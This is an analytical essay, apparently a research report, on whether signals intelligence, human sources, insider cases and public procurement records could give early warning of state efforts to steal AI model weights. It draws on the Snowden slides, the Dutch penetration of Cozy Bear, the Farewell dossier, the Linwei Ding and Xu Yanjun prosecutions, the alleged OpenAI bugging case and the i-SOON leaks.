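The slides include one clear case of a countermeasure that was ready before the attack. Using intercepted information, the NSA deployed it in 2009 against a particular attack in BYZANTINE HADES, its cover name for a series of intrusions it linked to China. On 21 and 22 October 2010, the attackers sent a disguised malicious PDF to four people, including the Navy's most senior officer and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The countermeasure, which had been in place for at least nine months, stopped the attack.

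In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a 2017 book on why states hack each other defensively, Buchanan writes that the NSA's defenders saw this attempt coming. They may have known in 2009 that the group meant to target these officers, or only how it built its malicious files. The second is more likely, because a group that had chosen four targets and prepared the file would have had little reason to wait until the following autumn. If so, the NSA had prepared for the group's method without having read a plan for this attack. It also had years of earlier activity to learn from, since a State Department cable quoted in the Washington Times (2011) dated the BYZANTINE HADES intrusions to at least 2003.

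Another case in the slides is closer to what an AI lab might face. The NSA learned from intercepts that a group it called AMULETSTELLAR was using a certain Yahoo email account. On Christmas Day someone used the account to send LinkedIn requests to ten generals and admirals. The agency issued ten advisories, found two more LinkedIn accounts, deployed four countermeasures and intercepted more than 2,000 of the group's emails. It had detected the activity at the stage of target research or recruitment. A LinkedIn request from a stranger is a very weak indicator, since engineers at AI labs presumably get them all the time, but one from an account already tied to a foreign hacking group by an agency is much stronger. These requests still didn't show what the group wanted from the officers.

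The NSA got furthest into an adversary's preparations in its operation against BYZANTINE CANDOR, a Chinese group within BYZANTINE HADES. *NSA Summaries*, Parsons's guide to the published Snowden documents, describes slides from June 2010 about the operation. The group had taken more than 2,500 files from two defence contractors. According to Buchanan, the NSA's network defenders asked the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, for intelligence they could act on. The unit first got into servers the group used as intermediaries and watched its activity from there. It then broke into five computers from which the group launched its operations. Parsons reports that the NSA attributed one of these computers to China's People's Liberation Army and believed it belonged to the team's leader.

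On these computers the NSA found information about "future targets", including biographies of senior White House officials, other government employees and staff of defence contractors. It also found the source code of the group's new tools. This is the best public example of an agency reading an attacker's preparations directly. Defenders could use the biographies and source code to protect those people against those tools. But a biography shows only that a group is studying someone, and the group may never attack that person's network. Neither Buchanan nor Parsons identifies an intrusion that failed because the NSA had the information about future targets.

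The discovery was also partly luck, because the NSA found the machines with the help of data from another hacking operation, ARROWECLIPSE, whose operators it could not identify. The group was already stealing from American organisations when the NSA got into its computers, so the access gave early warning only of later targets.

For model weights, a comparable find might be biographies of the engineers who run a lab's storage systems, stored with a tool built for the software those systems use. Recruiters collect biographies and security researchers build tools, but finding both on a military hacker's machine would be hard to explain innocently.

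### Intrusions watched in progress

Access to attackers' computers often reveals a theft only once it is under way. NSA (2011), an article in an internal newsletter, describes how analysts examining malicious files sent to Defense Department users in July 2009 found the address of a server that controlled intrusions by another Chinese group, BYZANTINE RAPTOR. Tailored Access Operations then gained lasting access to the server and could see instructions for a Chinese operation against the United Nations, and sometimes the documents the hackers had stolen.

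NSA analysts covering the United Nations wrote three intelligence reports from those documents. The newsletter describes this as a success and doesn't mention any warning to the UN. The NSA's term for collecting what another spy service has collected is "fourth-party collection". An agency that watches another state steal AI model weights may be able to take a copy too. If the victim is a foreign company, the agency may prefer to keep watching rather than warn it.

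The Dutch operation against the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear gave a much closer view. de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, published in January 2018 after a joint investigation with the television programme Nieuwsuur, relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. They said that in the summer of 2014, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD entered a computer network in a university building near Red Square. The network turned out to be Cozy Bear's, and about ten people were usually at work there. The Dutch also got into a security camera in the corridor, photographed everyone who went in, and compared the pictures with photos of known Russian spies.

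In November 2014 the group prepared to attack the US State Department. By then it had email addresses and login details for several officials, and it used these to enter the unclassified part of the department's network. According to de Volkskrant, the Dutch alerted the NSA's representative in The Hague after the group had entered. The Dutch may have seen the preparations and passed something on earlier, but in the published account the warning helped remove the intruders and did not keep them out.

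Dutch access to the attackers' network helped the Americans a great deal. For 24 hours the NSA and the FBI cut the intruders' connections to their control servers, which the Dutch located for them. The intruders kept setting up replacements, as National Journal (2017) also reports. The Americans eventually forced them out, but by then the group had used its access to send a deceptive email to someone at the White House and obtain that person's password. The hackers went on to read some of President Obama's email. So even with a view of the attackers' own network, the defenders did not contain the intrusion in time.

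The following year the Dutch watched the same group attack the Democratic Party and transfer thousands of emails and documents. They alerted the Americans again, but US officials took months to understand what the warning meant.

According to one of de Volkskrant's American sources, the NSA broke into the mobile phones of several senior Russian intelligence officers in late 2015. It learned that, right before a hacking attack, the Russians searched the internet for news about it. Such a search would be an excellent indicator because nobody has reported the attack yet, and it comes at the stage when warning is usually scarcest. But it leaves hardly any time to respond, and only an agency that already had access to the officers' phones could see it.

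Defenders can also use what they learn from one attack to respond faster to the next. The TUTELAGE slides describe a "Merry Christmas" phishing campaign that reached Defense Department users on 23 December. Analysts identified two web domains that the malicious software would contact, got approval to block them, and did so, all in under three hours. When the attackers returned a week later with a new domain, the response took less than 20 minutes. This is good incident response, but nobody appears to have known about either wave beforehand.

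### What the cases can show

These operations show that intelligence agencies can get inside hacking groups that work for powerful states and sometimes find preparations there, but not how often an agency would find a plan to steal weights.

Almost all the publicly known cases are successes. The NSA slides list their examples under the heading "Ops success stories", and the newsletter article was written to show staff that closer work between attackers and defenders was paying off. De Volkskrant's story has a different bias. It attributes the American leaks partly to a wish to prove that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, which Donald Trump refused to acknowledge. The AIVD declined to comment, and *Dutch spies caught Russian hackers* (2018) reports that Vladimir Putin's spokesman suggested the Dutch media were feeding "anti-Russian hysteria". The Independent provides some support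 for the story by citing officials who told The Washington Post that a Western ally had hacked the Russians' computers and office cameras, but those officials may overlap with de Volkskrant's sources.

One leaked slide gives an idea of how much the NSA missed. It lists the damage from BYZANTINE HADES as at least 30,000 incidents and 500 significant intrusions in Defense Department systems, 1,600 penetrated computers, and more than $100 million spent on assessing the damage and rebuilding networks (NSA, 2015). According to Parsons, the stolen material came to about 50 terabytes. The blocked email of October 2010 and the 500 intrusions can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the damage slide has no date, many of the intrusions may have come before TUTELAGE, and the other slides give examples rather than a count of every attack the NSA foresaw. But the slide does show that a well-funded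 agency lost a great deal to adversaries it had studied for years.

In another case, good intelligence seems to have arrived too late. Russian military intelligence attacked a supplier of voting software and then, days before the US election of November 2016, sent deceptive emails to more than 100 local election officials. A leaked NSA report on the months-long operation relied on intelligence that the agency had acquired only very recently.

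Agencies may learn about tools much earlier than about plans. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (2018) describes how Hungarian researchers matched the NSA's labels for foreign hacking groups to publicly known groups. The NSA may have been tracking some of the tools used by one group, Dark Hotel, in 2011, about three years before the wider security community found them. An AI company that had the NSA's list in those years could have searched its systems for the tools, even if nobody knew whether Dark Hotel was interested in AI.

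These cases apply only partly to weight theft. The NSA was defending networks where it had its own sensors, so it could block an attack it discovered without asking anyone outside government. A private AI lab stores its weights on its own servers or a cloud provider's, so an agency would have to give the warning, or the technical details, to the company. Most of the American examples are also about 15 years old, and a state planning a top-priority theft today has been able to read the Snowden documents and adjust.

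### Encryption and spoken orders

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to Parsons's summary of NSA slides from August 2009, the agency collected encrypted business connections and internet calls as they crossed cables and satellite links, but its systems could not pick up all of them. In some cases the NSA planned to store 15 minutes of traffic while it requested the key from another system. If it got no key, the traffic stayed unreadable. The agency wanted to fill the gaps by planting software on networks and devices.

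An agency with access to the attacker's own computer can get around encryption, because the computer has to decrypt a message before anyone can read it. This is one reason the Dutch access was so valuable. Such an operation is much more demanding than tapping a cable, and each new unit or contractor may need a separate operation. Sometimes it requires people on the ground. According to The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014), the NSA has its own human operatives who support its interception work.

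The agency's two jobs can conflict here. Buchanan explains in *Nobody But Us* that friends and adversaries now use the same software, security methods and service providers. If the NSA keeps a flaw secret to continue reading a hacking group's messages, the flaw may also remain in an AI lab's systems, where the hackers could find it.

Encryption usually leaves some metadata exposed, but metadata can point to the wrong people. Parsons describes an NSA experiment called SKYNET, which applied machine learning to phone records from Pakistan to find al-Qaeda couriers. It analyzed people's daily patterns, social contacts and travel. It flagged Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a probable courier. A reporter who covers militants may travel and make contacts much as a courier does. Similarly, a recruiter who covers AI labs may call the same engineers that a spy would.

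Attackers can avoid interception by using couriers or meeting face to face. If an officer tells the team in person to target a particular lab, there is no message to collect. The Dutch camera was in the corridor, so it could have shown the officer arriving but not what anyone said inside the room. The agency might still infer the decision from the team's later preparations, such as research into the lab's staff, but it would not have direct evidence of the order.

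### Contractors outside government networks

A government can also hire a private company to steal the weights. An intelligence agency that has spent years getting into a ministry's network might then see only a payment, because the research on targets and the tools are on the contractor's machines. Leaked files from such contractors can reveal some of this, but usually long after the work was done.

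It can also be hard to tell whom a hacker is working for. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6*, a scholarly discussion of Buchanan's book, some Chinese hackers worked for the army during office hours and for themselves in the evening. If an agency found the passwords of AI lab employees on such a person's computer, the hacker could have collected them for the state or to sell access privately. The lab should change the passwords in either case, but this uncertainty would make the find weaker evidence that a state planned to steal the weights.

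### Volume, translation and AI tools

Agencies can intercept far more than they can process. According to notes for an NSA presentation in The Intercept's *Elegant Chaos*, about 9,100 signals were within view. In 2008 staff were processing perhaps 100 to 140 of them, or 1% to 2%. By the time of the presentation they had reached about 500 and expected to collect 3,000 at once within a year, still only a third of the total. The presenter asked which signal to choose whenever equipment became free. An agency that had not made AI theft a priority might pass over the relevant signal.

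After a signal is collected, someone still has to pick out the message, translate it and recognise what it is about. The Chinese word for model weights, *quanzhong*, is also an ordinary term in statistics and finance, so a keyword search for it would return a lot of harmless text. Operators may instead use a code name for the target. A translator without technical training might see nothing unusual in a request for "checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during training.

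AI systems can now transcribe, translate and sort text at a scale no team of linguists could match, so they should ease this limit more than any other. Public evidence of how much they help is thin. In December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI labs' models, research and people, and that it was working with the labs to defend them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement cites no specific plot and does not mention AI tools for analysing intercepts. "Targeting" could mean anything from reading about the labs' staff to an intrusion already under way.

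The SKYNET experiment, an older example of automated analysis, had modest results. According to Parsons's summary, the NSA assigned 21 of 500 phone numbers or similar identifiers for collection and took this as a sign that it was on the right track. Today's systems are far more capable, but the base rate is just as low.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency can examine 5% of its relevant intercepts and that AI tools would let it examine all of them. If a plan appears in only one message, the chance that the message is examined would rise from 5% to 100%. But if the tools are no better than people at telling a real plan from innocent talk, false alarms would also rise twentyfold, from perhaps 10 a day to 200, and the share of alarms that are real would stay the same. Broader coverage is still worth having if the agency can check the extra alarms or the tools also become more selective.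 Neither broader coverage nor better selection would help with an order that nobody wrote down or a message that nobody could decrypt.

### Losing access

An agency's access to an attacker's network can end at any time, even if the attacker never discovers it. According to de Volkskrant, hacking groups often change their methods, and even a new firewall can shut an observer out. The Dutch were inside Cozy Bear's network for between 1 and 2.5 years. A theft that takes a state several years could easily outlast access of that length. If the access ended after the attackers had researched their target but before they started the attack, the agency might have a warning it could not update.

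Acting on what the access reveals can also expose it. If attackers find their servers blocked within minutes of setting them up, they may suspect that someone is watching. The Russians apparently did not realise they were being watched during the fight over the State Department's network. American officials later told reporters that a Western ally had helped, which angered the Dutch services and made them more cautious about sharing intelligence.

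Attackers can also copy an agency's tools. Buchanan describes a case in which Chinese hackers apparently watched the NSA's tools at work and then used them in their own operations. Buchanan considers such reuse relatively rare, but an agency that breaks into a hacking group's network to protect an AI lab risks giving the group better tools to use against the lab.

TUTELAGE was built partly to avoid such losses. It can make an attack appear to succeed when nothing has reached the target, so the attackers have less reason to wonder how the defenders knew. This works when the defender controls the network path the attack must take. It is much less useful if the planned theft depends on an employee, because the company would have to restrict the employee's access to the weights, and the employee might notice and tell whoever gave the order.

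## Human sources, approaches to staff and court cases

An agency that can't intercept an order to steal model weights may still hear about it from someone who was present when it was given. Thefts also come to light at the target company, when an engineer mentions an odd invitation or a stranger tells the company what one of its staff is doing. Court records often show when each sign appeared and who noticed it, which few other public sources do. They cover only cases that somebody discovered and prosecutors chose to bring, so they are a better guide to how thieves get caught than to how often they are caught.

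### The Farewell documents

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He worked in the directorate that collected Western science and technology, mostly through officers stationed abroad and known as Line X. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov that July, and the French shared the material with the CIA.

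Gus Weiss, who worked on the case at the White House, described it in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article in the CIA's journal. Vetrov supplied about 4,000 documents, which identified more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. The documents also showed which technologies the Soviet Union wanted. According to Weiss, Line X had already met between two thirds and three quarters of these requirements.

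The documents therefore came too late for most items on the list, though not all. They are still the clearest public example of one state reading another's requirements for stolen technology. An item on such a list is much stronger evidence of intent to steal than a published strategy, because someone has asked a spy service to get it. But the item may not specify which company the service will target or when, so it is not yet a formed plan.

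The Americans used the unmet requirements to deceive the KGB. In early 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply the Soviets with altered versions of what they were looking for. Weiss writes that faulty chips then ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. He is describing the results of his own idea, and outsiders have little means of checking his account.

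Vetrov volunteered; no Western agency found him by looking for a source in that directorate. The access lasted about a year, until Soviet police arrested him over a stabbing unrelated to espionage. The Soviet authorities later discovered his spying and executed him.

A similar list today that included one lab's model weights would be better evidence of a planned theft than anything in the public record. But the Soviet list existed because many ministries wanted foreign technology and a central commission had to sort their requests. A state that wanted the weights of one model could decide to steal them in a single meeting, and a source in another department would never hear of it.

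### An approach that investigators took over

Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. According to the US Justice Department, he used false names from at least 2013 to approach experts at aviation companies. He and his colleagues typically invited them to give a university talk in China, and paid their expenses and a fee. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation accepted such an invitation. GE made engine fans from composite materials that no competitor had managed to copy.

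By most published accounts, the engineer didn't report the approach. The FBI learned of the trip and went to GE, and the engineer agreed to cooperate after investigators questioned him. In January 2018, Xu asked for information on system specifications and the design process. With GE's agreement, the engineer sent a two-page document with a warning about proprietary information. In February, Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and began discussing a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018, when he travelled to the meeting. In November 2021, a US jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets and to commit economic espionage, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

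The first sign in this case was an invitation to give a talk, which engineers often receive. The later requests were much more informative. By February 2018 the investigators had good evidence of a formed plan, because someone who asks for a directory of files is choosing what to copy. They got this evidence because they controlled one side of the conversation and could safely let it continue.

Of the public cases, this is the closest to what an AI company would hope for, because investigators stepped in after recruitment had started but before the main theft. Intervening at that stage may be harder with model weights. Engine design know-how is spread over many documents and people, so Xu had to build a relationship and ask several times. An employee who can already read the weight files could hand over everything at once, which would give investigators fewer requests to learn from.

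### Linwei Ding and the unsearched logs

The case of Linwei Ding shows what happens when nobody notices the early stages. Google hired him as an engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecutors' chronology.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Began uploading confidential files to a personal account | Its systems logged file transfers, but it had not spotted these |
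| From 13 June 2022 | Received emails about a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up, at about $14,800 a month | Nothing about the job |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for the start-up | Nothing about the start-up |
| 2 May 2023 | Made the last of these uploads, which came to more than 1,000 files | Still had not spotted them |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own AI company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai | Nothing about the company |
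| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing | Nothing about the pitch |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, from China | Detected the upload and questioned him by 8 December |
| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Nothing about the flight |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | Knew that he was leaving |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the pitch, cut off his access, searched his records and found the earlier uploads |

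Google found the main theft about 19 months after it began. According to The Wire China, a tip to Google's security staff about Ding's activities in Beijing set off the search. Google's own records already held the evidence. Ding had copied text from internal documents into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

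Google had a second chance on 8 December, when Ding told the company's investigator that he had taken the recent files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The indictment doesn't mention any search of his earlier activity at that point. The delay mattered because he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), which must have been after he signed the statement.

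An undisclosed job offer from a foreign competitor would be a useful indicator, but it can come too late to prevent a theft. The emails in the indictment start about three weeks after Ding's first upload, so even if he had reported the offer the day it arrived, he would already have uploaded some of the files.

The sanctions report puts the amount he took at more than 2,000 pages, but at a hearing in June 2026 the government gave a total of 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered chips, networking hardware and data-centre software. A thief could not move a frontier model's weights out through a note-taking application, as he did with these documents, and would need another route.

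### Whether there was a state plan

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which US law defines as stealing them to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions and kept the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

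The June hearing addressed when Ding had formed an intention. The government had evidence from the autumn of 2023 that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies. His slides for investors cited a 2017 State Council notice on AI, he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, and an internal memo at Zhisuan discussed selling to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors argued that a jury could infer he already had the same aim in May 2022, when the uploads began. Chhabria did not accept that the 2023 evidence could show what Ding had intended at that time.

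MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding in the ruling that nothing at the trial connected Ding's colleagues in China with the government. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Criminal courts set a high standard of proof, but the prosecutors had Ding's emails, his travel dates, his company's papers and an 11-day trial, and they could not establish a state purpose behind the thefts. The simplest explanation is that no official ordered them. Ding knew from China's published policy that investors and officials would value this technology, and that may have been enough to motivate him. If so, an intelligence agency with perfect access to the Ministry of State Security would have found no plan to steal from Google.

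The label "economic espionage" can mislead for the same reason. Chhabria held in an earlier ruling in the case, reported by Courthouse News, that the offence does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, so the number of economic espionage cases cannot be taken as the number of state operations.

A court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to the start-up programme that had backed it. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

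### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, is a Saudi national who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with intercepting communications, but not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. The account of his conduct comes from the prosecution, no jury has tested it, and he is presumed innocent.

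According to the Department of Justice, the device was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before OpenAI found it, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* reports that he allegedly came back on 5 October, five days after OpenAI found the device, and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet and a second encrypted recorder. He later collected the bag and reported some items missing, but not the recorder, which the staff had removed. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to help identify him, informed the FBI and gradually disabled his access. It has reported no sign that anyone improperly accessed or took model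 weights.

The recorder, a small circuit board that sells for $13.99, led to the scheme's discovery about two days after someone installed it. That was probably before anyone could collect the device, but some information may already have been lost. The alleged preparations included questions about Wi-Fi and listening live, and if live listening worked, the listener would not have needed to retrieve the recorder.

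The reported chatbot records are unusual because they appear to show preparation. Prosecutors say that someone used an account belonging to Alfozan's wife to ask a chatbot how to build a continuous audio recorder, make it respond to speech, and encrypt and recover the recordings. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* notes that the accusation does not specify which chatbot. Some of the prompts included the device's unique hardware address, according to TechSpot. This is strong evidence once investigators have the device, because they can match the address to it. Before then, the questions would have meant little, since a parent building a baby monitor might ask much the same.

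Alfozan also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up executives, meeting rooms and calendars. Such searches are ordinary office behaviour and become suspicious only alongside the chatbot questions. But unless the chatbot was OpenAI's own, no single company held both sets of records before the investigation.

The evidence that a state was involved is thinner. Prosecutors arguing that Alfozan might flee cited his frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for a job on an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, describes an offer by the Saudi consulate to help fund his release. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer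 accused of planting bug in office*. All of this is compatible with a state operation, but also with a government that wanted to hire a skilled citizen and then helped him and his family when he was in trouble.

On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk. On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and told the court, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they asked the next day for his return to custody, with a hearing due on 3 December. The trial is set for 20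 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

A bail ruling concerns flight risk and does not settle guilt, but it does show how little a foreign contact and a job offer prove by themselves. AI companies employ many engineers from abroad, and plenty of them probably have relatives, friends or prospective employers close to a government. Treating such ties as proof has also led to mistaken prosecutions.

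### Approaches that staff report

Companies and agencies can also ask staff to report approaches, as the GE engineer could have done. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in April 2021 that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people on professional networking sites over five years. In October 2023 its head, Ken McCallum, said Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people online. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that approaches doubled.

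In the United States, companies cleared to handle classified work must report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The agency publishes a yearly analysis, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, which sorts the reports by region, method and technology. The methods include unsolicited requests for information, attempts to buy restricted products, job applications and phishing (deceptive messages meant to obtain passwords or install malware).

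Such figures are useful for strategic warning, because a rise in reports about one technology while the others stay level may mean that somebody has become more interested in it. But the figures are a poor measure of how many plots exist. A company that trains its staff well will send in more reports even if nobody new approaches them, and one persistent salesman can produce dozens of reports. An AI company with no classified contracts is not subject to the American reporting duty.

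Staff reports are much more likely to reveal a recruitment attempt when a foreign intelligence service approaches several people. Suppose that each employee who is approached has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of reporting it, independently of the others. If the service approaches five people at a lab, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If it studies the staff first and approaches only one person, the chance is 30%, and probably lower, because it will have picked someone likely to say yes.

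People fail to report approaches for several reasons. Some don't recognise the approach, particularly when it looks like a conference invitation. Others worry that a report will cast suspicion on them, or have already accepted money. Former employees, contractors and relatives may have nobody to report to. An employee who decides to steal on their own and looks for a buyer later has no approach to report.

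A case at Twitter suggests that intelligence agencies can notice an employee's relationship with a foreign government when the company has not. The Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes how the defendants allegedly obtained private information about users for Saudi Arabia. A jury later found one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty of acting as a foreign agent, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about the other employee in late 2015. By then, according to prosecutors, he had already been looking at users' data for months.

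### Applicants with false identities

Spies can also apply for jobs at AI labs. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In the filing, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The quoted passage doesn't include how many people applied or who sent them.

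Honest applicants very rarely use a false identity, so it is a much better indicator than a foreign contact. The company may also lawfully check for one during hiring, before the applicant joins. But a false identity doesn't reveal what the applicant wants. US prosecutors have brought many cases over North Koreans who took remote jobs under stolen identities, and most of those workers seem to have wanted the salary.

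The security training company KnowBe4 described one such case in July 2024. It had hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, which the applicant passed with a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. The new employee's laptop began to load malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security staff noticed this through ordinary monitoring and cut the machine off within about half an hour, and the company said it lost no data.

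Better identity checks would not have stopped Ding, who joined Google under his own name and worked there for three years before the first upload. They also can't reveal that a foreign service has already recruited an applicant who uses their real identity. Government agencies may have information on such people, but how far they can help with vetting is a separate legal question.

### Monitoring people who already have access

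AI companies have begun recruiting from intelligence services to watch for insider threats. Constantin, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, reports that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting and access controls. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Its offices keep private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. At Meta, the building that houses its most advanced AI lab is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

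None of these companies has published how many insiders its monitoring has caught, or how many innocent employees it has flagged, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. Locked areas and access controls reduce the number of people who could take the weights. Monitoring has to identify the few who intend to, and it may detect nothing when an employee has decided to steal but has not yet accessed a file.

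Google already had many of these measures in place when Ding worked there. According to the indictment, it restricted the secrets to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, trained employees to protect confidential information, and compared login locations with door badge use. While in China, Ding had a colleague scan his badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023. Google discovered this only on about 29 December, when investigators watched the entrance video.

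The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it look as if he was at work. A request to fake attendance is a good indicator that something is wrong, although the reason is usually undisclosed time off. If the colleague had reported the request on 4 December, Google would have learned of it more than 18 months after the first upload, but before Ding moved the files to his own computer.

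## Public documents, procurement records and leaks

A government's technology plans, its purchasing notices and its contractors' job adverts are often public, so an AI company can study them without waiting for an intelligence agency to share intercepts or source reports. Most published work on such material concerns China, where police forces, intelligence services and the military buy some of their hacking from private contractors. Leakers have released internal files from two of these contractors, i-SOON and Knownsec, so outsiders can compare what the companies did with what the public could have known at the time.

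### Turning a document into an indicator

An analyst first collects documents, keeping a dated copy of each because pages often disappear, and then translates them, now mostly with software. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, a study of the leaked files by the French security company HarfangLab, used AI models to transcribe, translate and summarise them. Such translations still contain errors. The study's list of targets includes a "Diplomatic Oil Service" in Kyrgyzstan and a "Navy Postal Service" in the Philippines. Both are probably email servers, because the Chinese words for "mail" and "oil" sound alike and a hurried typist can pick the wrong character.

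Some phrases mislead even when translated correctly. "Penetration testing" normally means an attack that the system's owner has agreed to. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of i-SOON staff and two police officers, *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, i-SOON used the term internally for hacking without permission.

The analyst then links the names in a document to real organisations. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) gives an example. In 2011, i-SOON's website linked to only two outside sites, both personal blogs. One belonged to a founder of the company and the other to someone using the name Liang Guodong, whom Recorded Future had already connected to web addresses that a hacking group used to steal passwords. Business records showed that a Liang Guodong had also invested in a firm founded by i-SOON's chief executive. That firm had the same address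 as i-SOON's Chengdu office and held 6.45% of i-SOON's shares. A shared name is weak evidence by itself, but the blog, the address and the shareholding also supported the link to i-SOON. US prosecutors later charged a man of that name, describing him as an i-SOON employee.

The analyst then compares the document with a baseline of ordinary ones. Chinese government bodies buy a lot of ordinary computer security, so a contract between a police department and a security company is not unusual. In 2021, Sichuan's provincial government even named i-SOON among its "top 30 information security companies", according to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024). Before calling a tender unusual, the analyst needs to know how many similar tenders the buyer issued in earlier years and how often buyers with no intelligence role use the same wording.

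Finally, the analyst tests innocent explanations. In 2010 a member of a US congressional commission on China told a House committee about a Chinese paper on how an attack could make the American power grid fail. The New York Times interviewed the paper's lead author, a graduate student in Dalian. He said he had chosen the American grid because the data were easy to get, and that he wanted to find ways to make grids more stable. Researchers in many countries publish such work. The analyst uses the baseline comparison and the test of innocent explanations to estimate a rough likelihood ratio, then applies Bayes' rule to get a probability.

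### What each kind of document can show

State technology plans show which technologies a government wants over the long term, but little else. China's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of leading the world by 2030. Mahmood argued in testimony to a House committee (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026) that China lacks the capital, talent and chips to meet its goals and must increasingly use illegitimate means. This is a reason to expect attempts at theft, but it doesn't help predict a particular one. At another hearing, David Shedd, a former acting head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, linked the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" to an estimated $600 billion a year in transferred wealth and knowledge, according to Small Wars Journal's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). Even if the estimate is right,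 a plan that had been public for 11 years gives no warning that a particular attack is near.

Procurement notices are more specific. They give a buyer, a date, a budget and a description of the work, so they can show that the buyer has set aside money for it. A notice usually shows a capability the buyer wants. It is evidence of preparation only if the work relates to a particular target, and buyers have good reason not to mention the target. In slides for OSSIR (2024), a French information-security association, the presenters ask whether i-SOON's public contracts included Trojan horses, which are malicious programs disguised as harmless ones. If they did, Chinese buyers may acquire even offensive tools through open tenders, though those tenders need not mention the intended victims.

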